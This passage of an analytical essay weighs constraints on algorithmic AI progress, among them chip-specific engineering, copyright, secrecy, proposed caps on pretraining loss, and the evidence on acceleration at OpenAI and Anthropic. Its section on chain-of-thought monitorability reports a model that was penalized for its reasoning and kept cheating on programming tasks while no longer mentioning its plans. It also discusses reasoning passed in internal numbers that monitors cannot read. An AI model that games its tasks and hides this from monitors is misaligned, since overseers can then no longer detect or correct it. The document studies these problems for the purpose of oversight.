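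Attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others, had this problem. It calculates a score for every pair of tokens, or about 67 million for a passage of 8,192 tokens. Standard programs wrote the table of scores to main memory, then read it back for the next step. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, divides the table into tiles small enough for the fast memory on the chip. It keeps running totals, so it never writes out the full table. The results are the same, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the speedup at 2–3× over standard programs.

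FlashAttention saves time without reducing FLOP, so whether it counts as algorithmic progress depends on the definition. The MIT paper leaves it out. Josephson's team included it with two other methods that help at every scale and measured a combined gain of 3.5×, while Gundlach's team found a gain of 1.33× for a partly overlapping set of changes. The different treatment of FlashAttention may explain some of that gap.

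Each new generation of chips creates new work for the people who write such programs. The peak speed of matrix multiplication rose from 1 PFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second on Nvidia's H100 to 2.25 on its successor, the B200. But the B200 has no more units for calculating exponentials, which attention also needs, and its on-chip memory is no faster, according to the project page for *FlashAttention-4*. If an older program spent half its time on multiplication and half on exponentials and memory access, one after the other, the new chip would speed it up by only about 1.4×.

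*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri et al., 2026) therefore redesigned the program. The new version calculates some of the exponentials on other parts of the chip, skips unnecessary corrections, and overlaps more of the remaining steps. It reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP (10^12 FLOP) per second, or 71% of the B200's peak, and is up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. The previous version reached 75% of the H100's peak, according to a handbook from the software company Modular. The redesign thus kept utilisation close to its previous level on a much faster chip, but did not raise it.

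Attention already uses 71% of the chip's capacity, so perfect use would make it only 1.4 times as fast. Later improvements have been small and uneven. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, made attention 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 in 24 test cases, but one important step, the forward calculation for models that read text from left to right, became 1.5% slower. Attention is also only one part of training. If it takes a fifth of the time, making it 7.3% faster shortens the whole run by less than 1.5%.

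### Lower numerical precision

Developers can also store each number with fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the data that a chip has to move, and can roughly double the peak speed on chips built for the shorter format. But 16-bit numbers can be halved only four times, to 8, 4, 2 and 1 bit. If each halving doubled the speed with no drawbacks, the total gain would be 16×. In practice the gain is smaller because rounding errors grow. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values, so developers give each group of numbers a shared scaling factor that fits those values to the group's range.

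*FLAMIA* (2026), a November paper on training with 8-bit and 4-bit attention, describes how converting numbers into the shorter format also takes time. Blackwell chips, which include the B200, multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. But training uses each of attention's six main blocks of data in two different multiplications, which usually need the numbers grouped differently, so a program has to make two converted copies of each block. Memory speed limits how fast this conversion runs, and the conversion can take up a substantial part of the time that lower precision would save.

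*FLAMIA* solves this by sharing one scaling factor across 32 consecutive tokens, a grouping that works for both multiplications. However, a later token can then influence how the program rounds an earlier one. During training, that could leak information about the text the model is supposed to predict, so the program also has to control which tokens share a factor. As precision falls, more of the work goes into handling side effects like these.

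### Gains that only keep utilisation level

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that much engineering of this kind only keeps utilisation from falling. In one example, a company trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The larger cluster spends more time passing data between chips, so utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilisation back to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times as fast, but an outsider sees only more chips and the same utilisation as before.

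If a forecaster counts that 1.5× as algorithmic progress and also counts the full growth in chips, the same gain appears twice. A forecaster can make a similar error when a new chip supports a shorter number format and researchers work out how to train with it. The gain can count as better hardware or better methods, but not both. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4× a year, which included more efficient use of hardware. Amodei did not publish a breakdown, so this is hard to check.

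How much optimization can speed up a program depends on how well optimized it already is. Byrnes guesses that it could make a hastily written program about 20 times as fast, and a program that has already had many months of optimization about 3 times as fast. Neither gain could compound every year on the same chips.

If hardware is fixed, chip-specific methods can add only a limited further gain. For example, a developer that already trains with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation could double its speed by moving to 4 bits and double it again by reaching 80% utilisation, for a total gain of 4×. At a rate of 10× a year, algorithmic progress produces the same gain in about seven months. Chip-specific gains could therefore help to start a software intelligence explosion, but they could sustain only a small part of it.

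### The hardware lottery

The chips in use also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. Hooker argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. For example, the main ingredients of neural networks existed by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to train deep networks. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to suit this work. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

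A method that is poorly suited to the chips can train more slowly than the standard one even if it needs far fewer operations. Suppose a new design needs a third of the FLOP but runs at 10% utilisation, while the standard design runs at 50%. The new design takes about 1.7 times as long, so a researcher who compares training times will reject it. Approximate forms of attention had a similar problem. They save operations by skipping or simplifying some of the comparisons between tokens, but memory was often the bottleneck. *Not All Attention Is Equal* notes that FlashAttention made exact attention about as fast as many of the approximations.

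LSTMs were also poorly suited to graphics chips. They process a passage one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. The MIT experiments counted FLOP, which doesn't capture this advantage, so the transformer's lead in training time was probably even larger than its lead in FLOP. Chip designers then adapted their products to transformers, which makes it harder for alternatives to compete.

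It is hard to tell how much the hardware lottery has slowed progress, because nobody knows how good the neglected ideas would have become with suitable chips and years of tuning. AI agents could reduce this effect by writing fast programs for unusual designs, a task where success is easy to measure. That would help ideas that lack only good software. If the chip itself is unsuitable, developers have to wait for a new one, so the delay would persist through an intelligence explosion on existing hardware.

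### Progress on restricted chips

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a strong model trained on restricted hardware. US export rules kept the company from buying Nvidia's H100, so it used the H800, a version with slower links between chips. Josephson reports that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many.

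Most of the saving came from doing fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only about 37 billion for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek's run needed about an eleventh as many operations as Llama's. The two companies therefore got about the same number of operations from each chip-hour. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which should have made its training faster than Meta's 16-bit training, but its chips had slower links and its model's design sends more data between them. DeepSeek's chip-specific engineering seems mainly to have made up for these handicaps.

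The DeepSeek case shows that a developer can make large gains without the best chips, but it is weak evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips. Mixture-of-experts was an existing idea that helps most in large runs, and DeepSeek still had enough compute for one. The chip-hours also exclude the experiments that came before the final run. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow the discovery of methods like these but not to stop progress, because methods that work at every scale would continue to accumulate.

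## Norms and rules against certain methods

The export rules that kept DeepSeek from buying H100s restricted its chips, but other rules and customs restrict methods directly. A technique can save a lot of compute and still go unused because researchers think it is bad science, because a law or contract forbids it, or because developers consider it unsafe. A company can also keep a technique secret, so everyone else has to rediscover it. In all these cases, developers can still get the gain once opinions, laws or publishing policies change. The effect on a forecast depends on how much gain a norm holds back and for how long.

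### Research taste

The best-known account of researchers' taste holding back a method is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. It gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalls that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed. They had spent years building human understanding of chess into their programs, and objected that people do not play by brute-force search.

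In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA funded a speech recognition competition in which many entries relied on human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to entries that used hidden Markov models, which learn statistical patterns from recordings and need much more computation. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to add, but that its benefits level off and methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake it.

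The essay doesn't estimate how long this preference delayed progress. In chess the delay was probably short, because the leading American program had already switched to broad search by the mid-1970s. Belle, a search machine from Bell Labs, had a rating of about 2,250 in 1983, roughly 550 points below Kasparov's level. At the 50 points a year that Grace found for chess programs, closing that gap would have taken 11 years. It took 14, so slow hardware explains most of the wait. The delay in speech recognition looks longer, because working systems based on hidden Markov models existed by the mid-1970s but became standard only about ten years later.

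Public tests did much to end both disputes. Chess programs played each other in tournaments, and from the late 1980s DARPA had the speech groups it funded run the same test and report their error rates. Taste should therefore matter least for changes that today's developers can test against pretraining loss with little compute. It matters more for ideas that show no benefit without a large training run, because someone has to believe in the idea enough to pay for it. If only 5% of a field works on an unpopular method, and progress is proportional to effort, work that would take the whole field one year takes 20.

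Sutton's examples are all cases in which methods that relied on computation outperformed those built on human knowledge, so they can't show how often a preference for human knowledge was right. Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, owe much of their success to the human insight that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Human knowledge also still shapes language models through the choice of training data, which seems to produce larger gains than model design.

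### Copyright and contract

Copyright law could restrict access to training data, which would take away some of the efficiency gain from better data. So far it seems to have raised the price of some text without making it unavailable. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Another judge in the same court ruled for Meta that month, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal because large numbers of machine-written books could ruin the market for the originals. These rulings don't bind other courts, and by late 2026 the Supreme Court had not settled the question. In the European Union, rights holders can opt out of commercial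 text mining, while Japanese law is more permissive.

Complying with the Anthropic ruling costs far less than breaking it. Under the ruling, developers may buy printed books and scan them, as Anthropic also did. At an assumed $20 a book, buying 480,000 books would cost about $10 million, less than 1% of the settlement.

A stricter rule that required permission for all training text would restrict developers more, but they would still have a lot of text to use. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), researchers collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute. However, the Llama models were already two years old or more, and the result is weak evidence about far larger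 models, which need more text than this collection holds.

The leading US developers restrict distillation by contract, forbidding customers to use model output to build competing models. They rely on contracts because US copyright law generally doesn't protect text without a human author. Breaches are hard to detect. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use.

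Because distillation mainly helps developers catch up, even perfect enforcement would hardly slow the frontier. A forecaster should lower only the catch-up rate.

### Secrecy

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's design, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. A year and a half later, it also hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model, R1, about four months after o1's release.

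Secrecy slows progress because companies repeat each other's work. In the idea-production equation, efficiency under steady growth is proportional to R^r, where R is research input. Suppose four equal companies stop sharing anything, so each can draw on only a quarter of the research. If r is 1, each eventually has a quarter of the efficiency it would have had with full sharing. If efficiency grows 3× a year, each company is then about 15 months behind. The growth rate returns to its old value, because research input still grows as fast as before. The actual delay is shorter because staff change jobs and rivals study each other's products. If every secret leaked within four months, the delay could not exceed four months.

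Secrecy also hides progress from forecasters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses "great and rare transparency" from a closed lab. Pachocki admits that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Published losses show how well a company's methods work but not what they are, so they are more useful to forecasters than to competitors who want to copy the methods.

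### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Reasoning models usually reason in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, which people or other AI systems can read for signs of cheating or deception. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations asked developers to consider how a design or training method affects this readability before adopting it, though no developer is required to do so.

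The recommendation discourages training that punishes a model for what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model penalized this way kept cheating on programming tasks but stopped mentioning its plans. The recommendation also discourages designs that reason without text by passing internal numbers from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information, while a list of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000 bits, almost 9,000 times as much. Passing more information between steps may improve ability by far less than that ratio, or not at all.

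Researchers at Meta and their colleagues built an early version of such a system, Coconut, on GPT-2, with mixed results. It solved 97% of the problems in a test of logical planning, compared with 77.5% for the same model using written reasoning. On school mathematics, it solved 34%, compared with 43% using written reasoning. It was also harder to train in parallel, because each internal step can't start until the previous one finishes.

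Developers give up nothing by following the norm if these designs stay no better than written reasoning, but they will be under strong pressure to drop it if one of the designs turns out to reduce the compute needed at large scale by 10×. Supporters of monitoring don't expect it to last in its present form. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to degrade further and says that developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors could be a condition for crossing a limit on development.

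### Proposed and adopted limits on capability growth

Other safety proposals would limit AI's capabilities or the speed at which they grow, whatever methods developers use. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing role in building its successors has sped up progress so much since about the summer that safety work can't keep up. Amodei proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, but doesn't want to halt training or technical progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people.

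Pachocki proposes "common limits," based partly on loss, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and says these limits could rise over time. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the piece, considers this a fancy way of setting no limits at all.

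AI companies have adopted much less than their leaders have proposed. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. AI companies also signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight but creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

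| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common limits based on loss and other measurements | Proposal from Pachocki |
| Limits on superintelligence relative to people | Proposal from Altman and Brockman |
| Legal speed limits on self-improvement | Proposal from Amodei |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic has begun |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors | Anthropic has adopted it |
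| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic has adopted it for one model |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary |

The 14-day wait slows research only slightly at the present pace of model releases. If a new model arrives every 13 weeks and makes research 20% faster than the previous model did, using the older model for the first two weeks lowers average research speed by under 3%. If new models arrived every four weeks, the loss would be about 8%. The rule would therefore matter most during a software intelligence explosion, when a company would also have the most to gain by dropping it.

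The pretraining delay hardly affects algorithmic progress, because research continues in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, six weeks of research would make the methods available to the later run about 14% more efficient.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a plan in which governments would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and restrict algorithmic research that makes the threshold less effective. At published rates of algorithmic progress of 3× to 60× a year, the threshold would have to be between 9 and 3,600 times lower after two years to keep the same ability out of reach. Barnett therefore expects governments to need some restrictions on research if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months.

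### What a cap on loss would leave open

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated in November 2026 how much progress developers could still make through later training under a cap on pretraining loss. The data cover 19 open reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, then fitted this equation:

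capability score = a + b · loss + c · release date

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient c, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c is 52% of their yearly improvement (interval 35% to 75%).

Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the models that matter. Progress at fixed loss would continue at about half the old rate, and companies would probably speed it up by putting more effort into later training. Results were similar for web pages, code and a mixture of other data, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI had measured loss only on code.

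Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and OpenAI's record offers evidence both ways. From GPT-4o to o3, released about 11 months apart, OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, so a cap would have removed almost none of that progress. But Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. If pretraining now accounts for more of the progress, a cap would remove more than half of it.

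The words "at most" also depend on conditions that a cap could change. Open developers can learn from the output of stronger closed models, so some of their gains at fixed loss may come from better pretraining elsewhere. A cap on every company would weaken those closed models too. Gains from later training might also become harder to find without better base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are unsure how much later training depends on better base models, but find it plausible that existing ones are already good enough. If so, later training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build still smarter systems despite the cap.

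The level of the cap would determine how soon it had any effect. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, but in almost three years at the old rate.

A cap would also let companies keep discovering better pretraining methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. Someone could steal the methods, or a company could use them all at once when the cap ended. Lorica reports that Anthropic has raised the same problem. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, because a temporary delay gives people more time, but they would much prefer one that also limited the overhang.

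### When a norm binds

A norm slows progress only if developers obey it and would otherwise have used a better method. The size of the loss depends on the best permitted alternative. If a forbidden method gives a 3× efficiency gain and a permitted one gives 2.5×, developers lose a factor of 1.2, or about nine weeks of progress at 3× a year. If no permitted method gives any gain, they lose the full factor of 3, or a year of progress.

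Whether developers obey a rule depends partly on how likely a breach is to be detected. Suppose a forbidden method would save a company $500 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion for the company to lose money on average by using the method. If the chance is 80%, the penalty only has to exceed $625 million. A developer could quite easily hide a change to its training methods from outsiders, so evaluators inside the company would make detection much more likely.

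Loss is a concrete number, but a company could manipulate it. Ivanov and Larsen's team both give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z. Larsen's team thinks auditors would notice anything so crude, and could inspect the training data and try to draw out abilities that a company had hidden. A new training objective would be harder to judge, since the company might have a legitimate reason for it. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to decide such cases.

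Competition also discourages compliance, because a company that obeys alone falls behind its rivals. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and will need government support. Barnett considers restrictions on research hard to verify between countries. Inspectors could, however, track and regularly interview researchers, and a secret programme might be hard to staff because relatively few people can advance the frontier. That advantage would largely disappear once AI systems could do the research themselves.

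A norm can spread without enforcement if it helps a company compete. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies usually then become more interested in adopting the practice. Competition for recruits could spread inexpensive measures such as using outside evaluators, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up a method worth a year of progress.

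### Norms as a scenario in a forecast

The idea-production equation has no term for a method that people know about but don't use, so forecasts that rely on it alone leave norms out. These include Tadepalli's simulations and the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model a slowdown in compute, which is a different constraint. Larsen's team, however, has modelled how several pacing proposals would change the path of capabilities.

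If copyright or researchers' taste held back some methods between 2018 and 2025, the measured rate of progress already reflects that, and discounting a forecast further would count the effect twice. The forecast needs adjusting only if a new norm appears or an old one ends.

A forecaster can treat a possible new norm as a separate scenario with its own probability, rate and duration. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 10× a year and a milestone needs 1,000 times the present level. Without new rules, the milestone arrives in three years. Suppose also a 20% chance that companies adopt a cap on loss that binds immediately and lasts two years. Capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so Ivanov's 52% turns 10× a year into 10^0.52, or about 3.3×. After two years, effective compute has risen 11-fold instead of 100-fold, and the milestone arrives after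 almost four years.

That assumes growth returns to 10× a year when the cap ends. If companies had stored up better methods during the cap and could apply them all at once, effective compute could jump back to its old path, and the milestone would still arrive after three years. The cap would then have delayed only the intermediate systems. A 20% chance of a cap therefore delays the average arrival date by between zero and a little over two months, and doesn't change the median. Separate forecasts with and without a cap are more useful than an average of the two, especially to someone deciding whether to adopt a cap.

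## Whether progress had slowed by late 2026

If one of these constraints were severely limiting algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed as the inputs to research became scarcer. By late 2026 the main public measures showed no slowdown, but the inputs hadn't become scarcer either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips, data centres and related costs in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The record can therefore show whether budgets grew fast enough to make up for ideas becoming scarcer, but not what would happen if budgets stopped growing.

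### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses, with a break in February 2026. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased model from November, which has an even lower loss.

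The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times. A straight line also fits the earlier period poorly. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed for almost three years, apart from a dip with the much larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 fall only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

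Even so, the acceleration is surprising, because scaling laws predict the opposite. In terms of effective compute, C, the law is:

L − E = a · C^(−p)

If C grows at a continuous rate g, the loss falls each year at a rate of:

p · g · (L − E)

As the loss gets closer to E, the same growth in effective compute reduces it by less. Suppose that E is 0.5, the loss is 0.90 and effective compute grows 10× a year. The refitted Chinchilla law implies a p of about 0.18, so the loss would fall by 0.14 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third. For the loss to keep falling in a straight line, effective compute would have to grow faster each year, and for the line to bend downwards, that growth would have to rise even more sharply.

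The formula also gives a rough check on what happened. L − E was smaller after the break than before it, so g must have risen by more than 7.1 times, whatever the values of p and E. If the effective compute of OpenAI's base models had been growing 10× a year before February 2026, it would have had to grow more than ten-million-fold a year afterward, which is absurd. If it had been doubling only every two years, it would have grown about 12× a year after the break, which is what a developer would get if its methods improved 3× a year and its training runs grew 4× a year. This suggests that growth was unusually flat before February and has been fairly ordinary since. The check assumes that the law's constants didn't change, but a different mixture of training data could change them.

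### Delayed research and other explanations for the break

In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information about OpenAI supports the same conclusion. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The company also had chips available that it had not yet used for larger pretraining runs. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then trained a few progressively larger models over the next five or six months. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months each, so some may have overlapped.

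gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It makes a prediction that later data can test. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If research itself has become much faster, the steep fall should continue. The unreleased November model can't settle this, because it came only about eight months after Spud.

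The change could also come partly from the data. OpenAI measures loss on code, and Raschka expects some of the gains from pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to train on. A model that trains on more code will predict code better, even if its ability elsewhere hardly changes. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break but doesn't rule it out.

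Other measures don't show as large a change in overall progress as the fall in loss would suggest. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index has a matching break in early 2026. In a research note from December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. A model can improve by predicting each token better, which lowers its loss, or by making better use of many tokens, as reasoning models do. Both raise benchmark scores, and the two capability indices let models use output tokens freely. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning until 2025 and from better prediction in 2026, the loss curve would bend sharply while the capability trend stayed fairly straight.

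METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its full reports. The hypothesis fits the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose capability scores rose steeply at almost constant loss. If it is right, a forecaster shouldn't multiply OpenAI's overall rate of progress by seven, because much of the change was in the source of the progress.

### Anthropic's loss curve and training compute

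The curve that Kaplan published in December runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

METR has since added a comparison of the two curves to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's account. Anthropic was finding improvements in pretraining in 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI's flat period probably had more to do with OpenAI than with a general shortage of ideas. But gw still has to explain why Anthropic's curve steepened without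 an obvious two-year backlog.

Faisal also reports Kaplan as saying that algorithmic progress has outpaced growth in raw compute. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said these included models that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. He also said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms rather than more compute alone, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models took.

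backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning. But the limit applies only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement is compatible with larger totals for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. The statement also gives no growth rate. It would be true if totals had stayed flat or if they had risen from 3×10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP.

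Still, the disclosure weakens the view that frontier models need ever larger training runs, though it is much weaker evidence that progress needs little compute. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, takes about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, or less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A large part of the rest probably went on serving customers, but the same budget also covers experiments, synthetic data and the company's own research agents. Small training runs could be the result of a very large program of experiments.

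### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside examination of progress at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

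METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, gives the underlying figures. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup in capabilities were 1.3× or 3×.

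When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4×. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also says its estimate could be too high if the historical rate was unusually slow, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

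METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI doing research accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and it thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

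METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) and no strong diminishing returns (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These findings bear most directly on the constraints on progress, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors.

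The redacted evidence wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict then reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions.

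### How much faster researchers would have to work

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the people doing the research, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of two rates, one for algorithmic efficiency and one for training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply the whole increase. For the total to double, the growth rate of efficiency must rise by a factor of:

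2 + (growth rate of training compute / old growth rate of efficiency)

This is 3 if training compute and efficiency previously grew at the same rate, and 2.5 if training compute grew half as fast as efficiency. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need compute to test ideas. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, making discoveries three times as fast with no extra experiment compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is about 10×, close to the 12× that Anthropic staff informally report. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assume, labour has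 to rise with the cube of the speedup, or 8 to 27 times.

A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with other evidence. By Amdahl's law, it requires AI to speed up at least 90% of researchers' work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". OpenAI's researchers valued their coding agents at 40% of their team's headcount, which implies that the agents multiplied labour by only about 1.7. With equal weights, that would make discoveries about 1.3 times as fast and raise overall progress by only 15–20%.

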